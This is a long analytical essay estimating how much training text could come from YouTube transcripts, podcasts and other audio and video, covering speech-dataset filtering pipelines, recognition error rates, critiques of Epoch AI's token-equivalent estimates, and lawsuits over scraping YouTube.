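At 10,500 tokens an hour, 80 million hours of continuous speech would hold 840 billion tokens, and 5% of that is 42 billion. For English, the same method gives 790 million hours and 415 billion tokens. FineWeb has 15 trillion tokens of English, so the English transcripts would increase it by only about 3%.

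Transcripts would probably increase the supply of Hindi text proportionally much more than the supply of English text. For the increase to be as small as it is for English, Hindi would need about 1.5 trillion tokens of filtered web text, a twelfth of the 18 trillion that Educating Silicon estimates for all other languages combined. If Hindi had 1% of that total, an illustrative figure of 180 billion tokens, transcripts would increase its supply by 23%.

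The speaking rate and the tokens per word in this calculation come from English. A tokenizer designed mainly for English would split Hindi words into more pieces, but it would do the same to Hindi web pages, so the percentage gain would hardly change. The shortness of the videos is a bigger problem. The median Hindi video lasts 29 seconds, which has room for 68 words at 140 words a minute. Many of the transcripts would be only a few sentences long, and a model cannot learn from them how a long explanation or argument fits together.

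### Whether transcripts would teach a model anything new

When the Whisper estimate appeared online, some readers thought it measured the wrong thing. One asked what a model would learn from YouTube, since GPT-3, OpenAI's large model from 2020, already knew English almost perfectly and would not improve with more everyday English. If the transcripts contained no new code, mathematics or medical facts, the model would not get better at those subjects either, only at predicting the kind of text found on YouTube.

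The same reader argued that the Chinchilla result had misled people about this. The Chinchilla researchers shuffled their data before taking smaller samples, so a model trained on a tenth of the data saw a tenth of the mathematics and a tenth of the code. Their formula describes what happens when a developer adds more of everything in the same proportions. Adding a trillion tokens of casual speech changes the mixture, and the formula does not predict how much that would help with mathematics.

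The estimate's comparison of transcripts with other text has a serious problem. Adding 1.3 trillion transcript tokens to a total for web pages, books and papers counts a token of gaming commentary the same as a token of a textbook. A filter could remove the commentary, but the usable share would be much smaller for a developer who wants mathematics than for one who wants conversation.

YouTube does contain some technical material. The random samples included class lectures and homework assignments, though nobody has published their share of the hours. If lectures made up 1% of the hours, an illustrative figure, they would total 24 million hours, or about 250 billion tokens, a quarter of the 1 trillion that Educating Silicon estimates for all academic articles.

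Even good lectures lose information when software transcribes them. If a mathematics teacher writes an equation on the board and says that this term cancels that one, or a programmer types code on the screen while explaining what it is for, the transcript keeps the explanation but not the equation or the code. Transcripts are likely to be more useful for subjects such as history, where teachers put most of the content into words.

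Conversation may be useful training data even if it adds little text. The critics who gave the low estimate of YouTube's text accepted that AI companies train on it, and they thought its value lay in showing models what spoken conversation looks like. People interrupt each other, restart sentences and leave things unsaid, and edited writing contains little of this. A developer building a voice assistant would want many examples, but a small part of YouTube could supply them.

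### Errors in recognition

The reader who raised the subject-matter objection also thought that transcription would fail where a model trained on the transcripts had most to learn, on words that were new to it. Speech recognition relies partly on a language model to estimate which words are likely, so when a speaker uses an unfamiliar technical term, the program tends to replace it with more familiar words that sound similar.

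This objection is stronger for new words than for new facts. A recognition program trained on text that includes a drug's name can correctly transcribe a lecture about a side effect that was absent from its training data. The program also uses the audio, so its transcript does not depend entirely on which words it rates as likely. As recognition programs are trained on more text, fewer terms will be unfamiliar, but the newest and rarest will remain difficult.

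The researcher who made the Whisper estimate also noticed in informal tests that Whisper often missed slang, heavy accents and unclear speech. These errors affect some speakers more than others, so a training set made from its transcripts could underrepresent whole groups of people.

Coats gives a mean word error rate of about 14% for YouTube's automatic captions, after filtering. The rate counts wrong, missing and extra words as a share of the words spoken. If errors fell at random, a 20-word sentence would have about a 5% chance (0.86^20) of containing none. In practice errors cluster in noisy recordings and in speech with certain accents, so many transcripts will be nearly perfect and others close to useless. The captions in the Australian and New Zealand collection come from videos posted between 2007 and 2022, and newer software could transcribe the same recordings again.

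Because the errors cluster, a developer could gain a lot by finding and discarding the bad transcripts. Coats describes a way to do this without a correct transcript for comparison. Researchers compressed the same recordings more and more heavily and ran speech recognition on each version. Heavier compression makes speech harder to recognise, so they knew roughly which transcripts should be better. In one example, "it's really fantastic that we" turns into "it rifle fantasy that wonder" at high compression. They used these transcripts to train a language model that scores any transcript from 0 to 1.

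Such a filter could make the problem of unfamiliar terms worse. It scores the text without checking it against the recording, so it may give a low score to a correct transcript full of rare words or dialect, and a high score to a fluent transcript that gets the key term wrong. The developer would then have cleaner text with less information that is new to the model.

A language model trained on a faulty transcript learns to predict the faulty words. A denoising autoencoder learns to restore a clean original from a damaged copy, and it has the clean original to aim for during training. Because of this difference, the comparison with denoising autoencoders doesn't support another suggestion, that transcript mistakes might help by making a language model more robust.

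Several readers proposed skipping the transcript and training models directly on sound, or on sound and video together. One expected developers to do this anyway, since a large model can learn more from a recording than from a smaller recognition program's transcript. Training on sound would avoid misspellings of unfamiliar terms and preserve tone of voice. Adding video would also capture equations on the board, though neither method would supply mathematics where the videos contain none.

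### Podcasts, phone calls and voice notes

Podcasts are mostly talk, but there are far fewer hours of them than of video. Epoch AI's analysis of what could limit AI training up to 2030 cites an index of 143 million podcast episodes averaging about 40 minutes. That is 95 million hours, which would hold about 1 trillion tokens if people talked throughout, or 4% of the ceiling for YouTube. Educating Silicon gets 0.75 trillion from 100 million episodes. Phone calls are a much larger source. UK users made 227 billion minutes of calls in one year, enough for 40 trillion tokens. The Whisper estimate includes a hypothetical case in which a government records these calls and keeps 1%, which gives 681 billion tokens at two per word. Educating Silicon estimates that people worldwide speak 1.9 trillion words a day on the phone, but reports no known large-scale collection of recordings except those kept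 by state agencies.

Two of the published figures for speech outside video contain mistakes. In a note on podcasts, Epoch AI multiplies 30 million new episodes a year by 10 minutes and 3 tokens a second and reports 2.7 billion tokens. The correct product is

30 million × 10 × 60 × 3 = 54 billion tokens

which is twenty times as much. The 10 minutes also conflicts with the average of about 40 minutes that the same analysis gives elsewhere, and using 40 would raise the result to 216 billion. Even that is less than 1% of the ceiling for YouTube, so the correction does not make podcasts an important source.

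The other, much bigger mistake is in the number of WhatsApp voice messages. WhatsApp (2022) reported that its users sent 7 billion a day, but Epoch AI puts the total at 7 billion a year, which is too low by a factor of 365. Epoch AI estimates that those 7 billion messages contain between 100 billion and 1 trillion seconds of speech.

The lower end of the range for seconds of speech implies about 14 seconds per note. At that length, 7 billion notes a day come to about 10 billion hours a year, or roughly 100 trillion tokens. WhatsApp users would record four times as many hours each year as YouTube's entire public stock contains, and nearly all of their recordings would be speech. The correction strengthens Epoch AI's view that private sources probably hold more data than public ones. But it doesn't give developers more training data, because WhatsApp's end-to-end encryption lets only the sender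 and recipients listen to the notes.

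## Transcripts and speech datasets already taken from online video

Every estimate of YouTube's text so far has included a guess at how much of the speech is worth keeping. Several groups have collected online video on a large scale and published how much they kept, but OpenAI never documented the best-known collection.

### A million hours for GPT-4

In April 2024, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos and trained GPT-4 on the text, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos to Train GPT-4*. OpenAI had run short of reliable English text in 2021 and developed Whisper to get more of it from video, according to Techzine's *OpenAI trained GPT-4 on millions of hours of YouTube audio*. 9to5Google's *OpenAI used YouTube videos to train GPT-4 against platform rules* reports that OpenAI's president,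 Greg Brockman, helped choose the videos.

At 10,500 tokens per hour of speech, a million hours gives 10.5 billion tokens. That assumes people talk throughout, which is plausible if OpenAI picked the videos for their speech. A million hours is about 0.04% of the 2.4 billion hours of public video on YouTube, or what people upload in 33 hours at a rate of 500 hours of video a minute. It is about 1% of the 98.6 million usable hours in the Whisper estimate, which is far too little to test the guess that 5% of YouTube is good enough.

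The figure comes from the newspaper's sources, and later accounts report it differently. Techzine's headline gives "millions of hours", but its article gives one million. Pleias, a French AI company, refers to more than a million transcripts. At YouTube's mean video length of 615 seconds, a million transcripts would cover only about 171,000 hours.

### Five documented datasets

Four of the five datasets below use YouTube videos under a Creative Commons Attribution licence (CC BY), which lets anyone reuse a video if they credit its creator.

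In *YODAS v3*, Chen, Takamichi and colleagues (2026) describe what they call the largest open speech dataset. They searched YouTube for words from each language's Wikipedia and downloaded the CC BY videos that came up. They left out every video already in YODAS v2, which holds another 550,000 hours.

Pleias built YouTube-Commons partly in response to OpenAI's use of YouTube. *Releasing Youtube-Commons* announced the first release, which covered 2 million videos. Pleias' current documentation, *YouTube Commons and EUVoxCommons Datasets Documentation*, lists 4.4 million videos lasting 1.09 million hours. That total includes an estimated 647,000 hours from a part of the dataset that Pleias is still collecting.

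*Granary* (Koluguri, Sekoyan and colleagues, 2025), from NVIDIA, combines European-language recordings from earlier versions of YODAS and YouTube-Commons with parliamentary debates and audiobooks, and filters them all the same way. *OLMoASR* (Ngo, Deitke and colleagues, 2025) starts from 3 million hours of English audio that came with transcripts, and gives the source only as the public internet.

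The fifth dataset is part of *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025), a large collection of openly licensed text for training language models. The dataset draws on more than 2,000 YouTube channels, chosen by hand for their original, speech-heavy content, and contains Whisper transcripts of 1.1 million of their videos.

| Dataset | Hours collected | Hours kept | Share kept | Tokens remaining | Languages | Licence |
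|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YODAS v3 | 1.4 million | 1.1 million | 79% | 11.6 billion | 147 | CC BY |
| YouTube-Commons | 1.09 million | no filter reported | – | 11.5 billion | about 195 | CC BY |
| Granary, YouTube part | 619,000 | 315,000 | 51% | 3.3 billion | 25 in the whole dataset | CC BY sources |
| OLMoASR | 3 million | about 1 million | about a third | 10.5 billion | English | authors advise research use only |
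| Common Pile, YouTube part | 470,000 | – | 87% of the text | 4.2 billion | English | CC BY |

The token figures for the first four datasets assume 10,500 tokens an hour, so they are too high if the recordings contain long silences. The Common Pile can be used to check that rate, because Kandpal and colleagues give both the hours and the size of the transcripts. Before filtering, 470,000 hours produced 21.5 gigabytes of text, or about 762 characters a minute. At 5.5 characters a word, that is 139 words a minute, almost exactly the 140 assumed for YouTube.

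After filtering, 18.6 gigabytes remain, or 4.2 billion tokens at 4.4 characters per token. Kandpal and colleagues give 4.7 billion, which matches a simpler rule of four characters per token.

The word counts for YouTube-Commons are much less reliable as a measure of speech because they include machine translations. Pleias announced nearly 30 billion words from 2 million videos, or about 15,000 words per video. Saying that many words would take an hour and 47 minutes at 140 words a minute, but the videos in the first part of the dataset average only 12 minutes. Oumi, which makes software for training models, describes the dataset as containing 22.7 million original and translated transcripts from 3.2 million videos, about seven per video, with a total of 45 billion words. Dividing both word counts by seven leaves 4 billion to 6 billion words that people spoke.

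Companies have larger collections that they do not release. Chen and colleagues put some at more than 10 million hours, and Pleias lists about 5 million hours for the third version of Whisper. Ten million hours of continuous speech would contain 105 billion tokens, about 0.3% of a 33-trillion-token training set.

### How the filters work

The steps in Granary show how raw audio becomes a transcript:

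1. Whisper processes each recording once to predict its language, then again to transcribe it in that language.
2. A separate program, a voice activity detector, marks the stretches in which someone is speaking, and Whisper transcribes only those. The researchers added 0.4 seconds of padding to avoid cutting off words.
3. The pipeline discards segments in which the language Whisper detects differs from the one on the label.
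4. It discards text that Whisper has probably invented. Signs of this include repeated phrases, implausibly long words, and stock phrases such as "Thank you very much" or, in French, a credit for Radio-Canada's subtitles.
5. It discards segments with far too many or too few characters for their length, since these often contain no speech or have a bad transcript.
6. It discards segments with characters from outside the 25 languages' alphabets and a list of common symbols.
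7. A language model restores punctuation and capital letters. If its version differs from Whisper's by more than 5% of the characters, the pipeline keeps Whisper's.

The filters kept 53% of the hours from YODAS and 48% of those from YouTube-Commons. They kept only 75% of the parliamentary debates and audiobooks, where someone is speaking clearly almost all the time, so some of the loss on YouTube must come from the strictness of the filters.

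None of the five groups describes a separate filter for music. In Granary, the voice detector should skip instrumental passages, and the character-rate check should catch some slow singing. But a clearly sung song could pass every step, and its lyrics would enter the dataset as speech. Pleias notes that many of its recordings have background music.

Chen and colleagues cut YODAS v3 by 21%, from 1.4 million hours to 1.1 million, by removing duplicate videos. But a keyword search can return the same video many times, so this reduction is weak evidence of how much of YouTube consists of copies. Ngo and colleagues compared transcripts using five-token sequences to find pairs with about 75% overlap, and removed 505,000 of 17 million transcripts, or 3%. Removing all duplicates from the web dataset FineWeb would cut three-quarters of it. The much smaller share for video transcripts supports treating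 video differently from repeated copies of the web.

The largest losses in OLMoASR come from checking the transcripts that people had uploaded with the audio. Cutting the recordings into segments reduced 3 million hours to 2.4 million, and requiring both sound and text to be in English left 2.01 million. Ngo and colleagues then tested several filters separately on those 2.01 million hours:

| Filter | Hours left | Share left |
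|---|---|---|
| Remove transcripts with repeated lines, a sign of automatic captions | 1.21 million | 60% |
| Also remove transcripts mostly in capital letters | 1.14 million | 57% |
| Compare the uploaded transcript with a machine transcript and remove poor matches | 0.91 million | 45% |

The comparison with a machine transcript was fairly lenient. It removed a whole transcript only if the differences came to more than half the words, and a single segment only if they came to more than 70%. It improved speech recognition despite removing data. The smallest OLMoASR model had an average error rate of 37.2% without these filters and 20.7% with the comparison alone.

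A developer who wants text could recover much of what these checks removed by transcribing the badly captioned recordings again. The two-thirds of OLMoASR's hours that passed the language check are therefore a better guide to how much speech that developer could use than the third left after all the checks.

Automatic captions have also improved. In tests on seven languages, Chen and colleagues nearly always got the best recognition results when they kept captions that matched the audio poorly, whereas training on YODAS v2 had sometimes failed completely without heavy filtering. Manual subtitles fell from 20% of YODAS v2 to 3.7% of the new version, and Chen and colleagues suggest that people write fewer by hand because automatic captions are better.

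### What the yields say about the usable share

These filters test whether a transcript matches clear speech in the right language. They don't test whether the speech is informative, so they would keep a clear recording of someone reading lottery numbers. Kandpal and colleagues went further and removed text that was abusive, very short or a near-duplicate of another document, but they did not run the transcripts through the quality classifier they used on web pages.

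Granary's 51% is therefore closer to a speech share than to a usable share, and it lies within the 30% to 60% that the random samples of YouTube suggest. If the same filters kept 51% of all public video, the result would be

2.4 billion × 0.51 × 10,500 = 12.9 trillion tokens

A developer would still have to decide which of those transcripts were worth training on. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that 10% to 40% of web text is worth training on. If the same were true of the transcripts, 1.3 to 5.1 trillion tokens would remain. Using 5% of video time, as the Whisper estimate does, is equivalent to keeping about a tenth of what passes Granary's filters.

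The share for YouTube as a whole could be higher or lower than 51%. That figure comes from captioned videos that collectors found by searching, and these probably contain more speech than a typical upload. But the language check threw out good speech whenever its label was wrong, and a developer who wanted text in any language could keep that speech. Running the filters on a random sample of video identifiers would show whether 51% is too high or too low.

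Kandpal and colleagues seem to have valued the YouTube transcripts in the Common Pile less than some of its other text. In the main training mixture, they used the transcripts once but repeated Wikipedia's family of sites and the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange six times. The transcripts made up 0.47% of that mixture. Kandpal and colleagues left them out of the final training stage, for which they chose only high-quality sources.

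### How the choice of videos changes the result

YODAS v3 and YouTube-Commons both consist of CC BY videos from YouTube, but their mixes of languages are very different. English makes up 67% of the hours in Pleias's table for YouTube-Commons, although the same document also gives a figure of 40%. In YODAS v3, it makes up less than 2%. The random samples imply that English makes up about a third of YouTube as a whole. Chen and colleagues deliberately searched for equal amounts of each language for YODAS v3, so its totals reflect how hard they searched as well as how much video exists.

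Arabic and Welsh have the most hours in YODAS v3, about 25,000 each. Chen and colleagues labelled each video's language from its YouTube locale, because detecting the language from the audio would have taken too many resources. Such labels can be badly wrong. In an earlier version of YODAS, Koluguri and colleagues could keep only about 20% of the hours labelled Bulgarian or Ukrainian. If the Welsh labels were equally poor, about 5,000 hours would remain, enough for about 53 million tokens.

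Transcripts might add more to the supply of text in Hindi than in English, but YouTube-Commons has only 13,156 hours of Hindi, less than 0.02% of the roughly 80 million hours of Hindi video on YouTube.

Searches also find longer videos than random sampling does. The mean length is about 16 minutes in YODAS v3 and 25 in the Common Pile, compared with ten in the random samples. Videos under a minute make up 24% of YODAS v3 but about half of a random sample. A yield based on these longer videos will be too high for YouTube as a whole, where Shorts are common.

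The Common Pile took its YouTube text from hand-picked channels. Choosing those channels excluded most of the site, while the filters applied afterward removed only 13% of the remaining text. The 87% that passed the filters therefore shouldn't be applied to YouTube as a whole.

### Recognition errors on real recordings

Transcript quality depends heavily on the recording. Ngo and colleagues tested Whisper large-v3 on many kinds of English speech.

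| Recordings | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| Clearly read audiobooks | 2.0% |
| TED talks | 3.9% |
| Phone calls between friends and family | 14.0% |
| Meetings, with a headset for each speaker | 16.0% |
| Interviews with speakers of African American English | 18.7% |
| Dinner parties | 26.8% |
| Meetings, with one distant microphone | 34.2% |

Both meeting rows come from the same collection, so the microphone alone roughly doubles the errors. Many people who post on YouTube film on a phone from across a room, so their videos are likely to have the same problem. A lecture recorded with a good microphone might be about as easy to transcribe as a TED talk, while the transcript of a family party might have errors in a quarter of its words.

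The average error rate on seven sets of longer recordings, including talks, company earnings calls and interviews, was 9.8%. That is somewhat lower than Coats's 14% for YouTube's older automatic captions, though the figures come from different recordings. Ngo and colleagues published their tests in August 2025, so newer programs may do better.

Comparing languages is harder, because error rates also depend on the size of the model and the amount of training data. Koluguri and colleagues trained the same type of small model on parliamentary speech in two languages. It got 7.3% of words wrong in English after training on 14,000 hours of speech, and 20.4% wrong in Croatian after training on 2,100 hours.

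The small models that Chen and colleagues trained on YODAS v3 had word error rates of 11% for Portuguese, 14% for German, 15% for Russian, 17% for French and 21% for Vietnamese. For Japanese, the error rate was 28%, counted in characters instead of words. They tested the models on recordings of volunteers reading sentences aloud, which are easier to recognise than conversation. They started from a small model that could already recognise speech and trained it on only about 100 more hours in each of these languages. A model from a developer with a large program would make fewer errors in all of them. The languages with the least text on the web also tend to have the least recorded speech with good transcripts, so recognition is likely to be worst in the languages where new text would be most valuable.

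### YouTube's terms and Google's own use

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Bloomberg in April 2024 that transcribing YouTube videos to train AI would be a "clear violation" of the company's policies, as Gizmodo reports. A few days later, the New York Times reported that both OpenAI and Google, which owns YouTube, had trained models on YouTube transcripts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Google reportedly used transcriptions of YouTube videos*. Techzine says Google did not object to OpenAI's use of the transcripts because Google was using them too.

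Google already holds YouTube's video files, captions and upload records, so it does not need to scrape the site or get past the technical blocks that slow down outside researchers. It also holds private and unlisted videos, though that does not settle whether it may train on them.

A Creative Commons licence gives the creator's permission to copy a video but does not change YouTube's rules on downloading. The licence may also be invalid, since people sometimes upload someone else's work and mark it as free to use. Kandpal and colleagues call this licence laundering, and excluded YouTube-Commons from the Common Pile because of it. YouTube-Commons draws on about 721,000 channels, far too many to check by hand. The Common Pile uses 2,000 channels, which is few enough to check, but they supplied less than half as many hours as YouTube-Commons.

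### Lawsuits over scraping

The first lawsuits alleged unjust enrichment rather than copyright infringement. In 2024, the YouTube creator David Millette sued OpenAI and then Nvidia, arguing that they had profited unfairly from his videos, according to Tom's Hardware's *YouTube creator sues Nvidia and OpenAI for ‘unjust enrichment’*. His suit against Nvidia followed accusations, partly based on a leaked email, that the company was scraping more than 400,000 hours of video a day. Even at that rate, Nvidia would not have kept up with the 720,000 hours people were uploading each day.

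Journalists and researchers have identified datasets that several companies used. It emerged in 2024 that Apple had trained open-source models on YouTube subtitles without permission, according to PhoneArena's *Apple accused of scraping millions of YouTube videos*. Much of the current litigation concerns Panda-70M, a dataset that lists the URLs and timestamps of YouTube clips. It does not contain the videos, so anyone training on the clips has to download them.

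In April 2026, three groups of YouTube creators sued Apple over its use of Panda-70M, which Apple researchers had mentioned in a paper on generating video. Android Authority's *Apple sued for allegedly scraping 70 million YouTube videos* describes their argument that extracting each clip is a separate act of scraping. The headline's 70 million refers to clips, and one video can supply many of them.

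The creators rely on Section 1201(a) of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law that bans bypassing technical controls on access to copyrighted work. Their claim concerns how a company obtained the videos, so it is not directly answered by the argument, common among AI companies, that training is fair use.

In its reply, Apple pointed out that anyone can watch the videos for free: "No password. No payment. No lock. No key." HotHardware's *Apple Defends Scraping YouTube Videos For AI Training In Copyright Case* explains Apple's argument that YouTube's measures limit what a viewer may do with a video but don't control access to it. At a hearing on 1 October, Apple added that any access controls were too "ineffective" for the law to protect, as Eslinger (2026) reported in *Apple Says YouTube's Bad Protections Doom AI Scraping Suit*.

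Judge Richard Seeborg let the case proceed later that month. He found that YouTube's measures restrict access to its platform and streaming technology, and that reaching the videos another way can count as circumvention, according to TechCentral.ie's *Lawsuit against Apple over scraping YouTube videos to go ahead*. The creators claim that Apple avoided YouTube's blocks by using virtual machines that kept changing their internet addresses.

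Other judges have reached similar decisions:

- A similar case against Snap passed the same stage in August 2026.
- On 2 October, a California judge allowed the case against ByteDance, TikTok's owner, to continue. The judge found it plausible that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections, according to Atkins (2026), in *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit*.
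- A New York judge refused to dismiss a proposed class action against Runway AI, as Lidgett (2026) reported in *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* on 2 November.

Cases against Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Amazon were still pending in October. No court has yet found any of these companies liable. At this stage, a judge decides only whether the claims would be valid if the creators' account of the facts were true.

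Apple and ByteDance face these claims over models that generate video, but the argument could apply equally to transcripts. A developer has to get a YouTube video's audio before running Whisper on it. If the creators win, getting that audio could be unlawful even if the developer keeps only the transcript.

### Who can use the stock

The two latest versions of YODAS together hold 1.65 million hours without overlap. At 10,500 tokens an hour, that is 17 billion tokens, or 0.05% of a 33-trillion-token training set. YouTube-Commons would add some videos, but it draws on the same pool of CC BY material, and nobody has published how much the collections overlap. Pleias says its first release was far from covering all the freely licensed video on YouTube, so this supply could grow several times over and still be a very small share of the training set.

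Google has access to at least 2.4 billion hours of YouTube video, more than 1,400 times as much as YODAS, so it could realistically use the 1.3 trillion to 5.1 trillion tokens that might survive filtering. Competitors would have to license the videos, or scrape them and risk losing in court. Scraping even the 5% of hours in the Whisper estimate would mean getting past YouTube's blocks to download about 700 million videos, at the mean length of 615 seconds.

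## Epoch AI's two estimates of video in text-token equivalents

After filtering, even Google would get only about 1 to 5 trillion tokens of text from the speech on YouTube. Estimates that also count the images in video are far higher. Epoch AI published two in 2024. In June it put all online video at the equivalent of 1,350 trillion text tokens, and in August at about 220 trillion. Both start from nearly the same number of hours on YouTube, so the difference comes from how each gets from those hours to a token total.

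### How pictures become tokens

A language model that accepts pictures relies on a separate program, an image encoder, to turn each picture into a series of tokens it can process alongside text. These tokens often come from a fixed list called a codebook, much as the pieces of words in text come from a tokenizer's vocabulary. The developer decides how many tokens each picture gets. More tokens preserve finer detail, such as small print, but require more compute.

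For its August estimate, Epoch AI collected several figures for the number of text tokens in a picture. They differ by a factor of several hundred.

| Basis of the figure | Picture size in pixels | Text tokens per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of information content, 2020 | 32 × 32 | 2 to 4 |
| Compact encoder, 2024 | 256 × 256 | 22 |
| OpenAI's charge for a picture sent to GPT-4o, June 2024 | 512 × 512 | 255 |
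| Encoder with a large codebook, 2023 | – | about 290 |
| Chameleon-34B, a model trained on text and pictures | 512 × 512 | 1,024 |

The figure of 22 includes an adjustment for the size of the codebook. The compact encoder uses 32 tokens per picture and chooses each from 2^11, or 2,048, entries, so a token can carry at most 11 bits. Text tokenizers typically have about 2^16 entries, or 16 bits. Epoch AI therefore calculated

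32 × 11 / 16 = 22 text tokens

This compares the most information each kind of token could carry. Real text carries less because earlier words make some tokens much more likely than others, and real images carry less because neighbouring parts of a picture are also predictable. The calculation also doesn't measure whether the information is useful to a language model, so it counts the bits that record the exact colour of a wall as well as those that record a road sign.

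The lowest figure in the table, two to four tokens, comes from Henighan and colleagues, who estimated that a 1,024-pixel picture gives an information gain worth two or three words. A frame of high-definition video has about two million pixels, so their figure is best treated as a minimum.

### The June 2024 estimate

The compromise of 30 tokens per picture that Villalobos and colleagues chose is a geometric mean, the square root of the low and high values multiplied together:

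√(3 × 300) = 30

The geometric mean is a sensible way to combine two guesses a hundred times apart, since the result, 30, is ten times the lower guess and a tenth of the higher. An ordinary average would have given about 150, so the choice of average alone can change the estimated text-token equivalent of all online video by a factor of five.

For video, they treated each second as worth one independent picture. The rest of the calculation is short:

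1. People upload 500 hours of video to YouTube a minute, which is 500 × 3,600 × 525,600 = 946 billion seconds a year.
2. Ten years at that rate gives 9.5 trillion seconds.
3. At 30 tokens a second, YouTube holds 284 trillion tokens.
4. YouTube accounts for 7% of internet traffic, so dividing by 0.07 gives about 4,050 trillion tokens for all video.

The results Villalobos and colleagues published are about a third of these, at 100 trillion tokens for YouTube and 1,350 trillion for all video. Both figures match a rate of 10 tokens a second, since 9.46 trillion × 10 / 0.07 is 1,350 trillion. They don't mention that rate in their appendix, and they repeat the figure of 30 in a note to the chart of data stocks in their online summary. They may have kept a result from an earlier version, or counted one new picture every three seconds without saying so.

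Epoch AI concluded that adding video would not change its forecast much, because the stock of video was similar to that of web text. At 1,350 trillion tokens, video is already 2.6 times the 510 trillion tokens of text. With the inputs Epoch AI states, it would be eight times as much, which is hard to call similar.

The last step, dividing by YouTube's share of traffic (0.07), is the weakest. It implies that the rest of the internet holds 13 times as much video as YouTube, because it assumes that search engines, shops and news sites hold video in proportion to their visitors. TikTok, by the estimate discussed earlier, holds about as many hours as YouTube, so the remaining sites would have to hold about 12 times as much video as TikTok. Villalobos and colleagues defend the step in a footnote by arguing that other platforms are unlikely to hold more varied and useful video than YouTube. If that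 is right, the total should be at most about twice the amount on YouTube, but the division makes it 14 times that amount.

Epoch AI also used traffic shares to estimate the total text on closed platforms, but the results show that the method is unreliable. Scaling up from Facebook gives 3,000 trillion tokens, while scaling up from Reddit gives 140 trillion for the same total.

According to another footnote, nearly all the useful information in videos may be in the spoken words. Villalobos and colleagues put speech at no more than 4 to 5 tokens a second. At 5 tokens a second, the 9.5 trillion seconds of video on YouTube would hold 47 trillion tokens if people talked throughout. At the speaking rate used earlier, 2.9 tokens a second, the total would be 28 trillion. If the footnote is right, most of the tokens in the estimate come from pictures, which add little useful information.

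### The August 2024 estimate

Two months later, Epoch AI estimated the amount of video again in a study of what might stop the growth of AI training before 2030. This time it used the random samples of YouTube instead of the upload rate. The 2.4 billion hours calculated earlier come to 8.6 trillion seconds, which Epoch AI rounded up to 10 trillion for the whole internet. At 22 tokens a second, that is 220 trillion tokens.

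In June, Epoch AI multiplied YouTube's total by 14 because YouTube accounted for 7% of internet traffic. In August, it cited the same 7% share as evidence that the whole internet probably did not hold much more video than YouTube. The table shows the effect of each input separately.

| | June, with the stated inputs | June, as published | August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds of video on YouTube | 9.5 trillion | 9.5 trillion | 8.6 trillion, rounded up to 10 trillion |
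| Tokens per second | 30 | 10 (implied) | 22 |
| Tokens before scaling up | 284 trillion | 95 trillion | 220 trillion |
| Scaled up by traffic | × 14.3 | × 14.3 | no |
| All video | 4,050 trillion | 1,350 trillion | 220 trillion |

The published June estimate is less than half the August one before the traffic multiplier is applied, and six times as large afterward. At the stated 30 tokens a second, the June total would be 18 times the August one, with the multiplier still accounting for most of the gap. The August method is better. It may leave out too much video, since TikTok alone could double the hours, but a factor of two is a much smaller error than the multiplier's factor of 14.

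Epoch AI also counted 10 trillion images, which at 22 tokens each would add 220 trillion tokens. It rounded the sum for video and images to 400 trillion. The number of images is based on how many photographs people take, about a trillion a year, rather than how many they publish. Many of those photographs never leave the owner's phone or private cloud storage, so the image half of the 400 trillion includes private data, while the YouTube half covers only videos that anyone can watch.

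### Repeated frames and unread slides

Most video changes little from one second to the next, but the estimate counts each second as a new picture. Suppose a lecturer shows a 40-word slide for a minute. The words would make 50 tokens if typed out, but the estimate counts the minute as 1,320 tokens because it includes the same slide 60 times, at 22 tokens each.

The compact encoder would also probably lose most of the words on the slide. Its 32 tokens of 11 bits each hold 352 bits, or 44 bytes, enough for about eight words of plain text. The lecture counts as 26 times the text on its slide, but that figure relies on an encoding that could preserve hardly any of the text. An encoder with hundreds of tokens per picture could keep the words, but it would raise the token count more than tenfold even though the slide would be the same.

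Epoch AI was aware of the repetition and compared file sizes to gauge it. A high-resolution image takes about 2 megabytes, and an hour of video about 1 gigabyte, or 0.28 megabytes a second. Epoch AI concluded only that a second of video holds less information than ten images, but by its figures a second of video is about a seventh the size of a single image. If an image is worth 22 tokens, a second of video would then be worth about 3, and 10 trillion seconds would hold about 31 trillion tokens instead of 220 trillion. That is close to the ceiling of 25 trillion tokens for the speech on YouTube.

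File size is only a rough guide. Large photographs have more pixels than video frames, and compression software is designed to preserve what people notice, which may differ from what a model can learn from. But most of the correction is probably justified, because video compression saves so much space by not storing what stays the same between frames.

Epoch AI estimated that a picture or a second of video is equivalent to 2 to 290 text tokens, and called this an extremely rough guess. On that estimate, 10 trillion seconds of video would be equivalent to 20 trillion to 2,900 trillion tokens.

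Token equivalents also make video look very easy to produce. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if the 7 billion image sensors made in 2020 all recorded for a full year, they would capture a thousand times as much video as existed online. By comparison, ten million people typing 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars in wages. If the same people wore cameras for those hours instead, they would record 2,300 trillion token equivalents, about 26 times as many tokens as they would have typed. Most of that video would show desks and corridors. Token equivalents give a second of empty corridor the same value as a second of surgery, so they are more useful for planning storage and compute than for judging what a model could learn.

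### Sound counted separately

Epoch AI estimated that there are 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds of public audio. The podcasts counted earlier make up about 350 billion seconds, and the 100 million songs on Spotify another 24 billion. The rest, beyond these 374 billion seconds, must be other recordings or a margin for error.

To convert sound to tokens, Epoch AI used the output of neural audio encoders, which can compress a recording to less than 1,500 bits a second at good quality. At 16 bits per text token, that is at most 94 tokens a second, which Epoch AI rounded to 100. This gives a total of 50 to 100 trillion tokens.

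This rate is 32 times the token rate of a transcript of someone speaking at 140 words a minute. The encoder has to preserve the speaker's voice, the echo of the room and any background music as well as the words. Some of that would help a model that needs to speak or recognise emotion, but a podcast's audio does not contain 32 times as many facts as its transcript.

Epoch AI left out the soundtracks of videos because they overlap with the pictures. The overlap with its video estimate is smaller than this suggests, because the figure of 22 tokens a second comes from an encoder for still pictures, which stores no sound. Both totals therefore omit the soundtracks. Including them at 94 tokens a second would add 940 trillion tokens, over four times the value given to the pictures, while counting only the words would add at most 29 trillion. The choice of how to count soundtracks therefore affects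 the total more than all podcasts and music combined.

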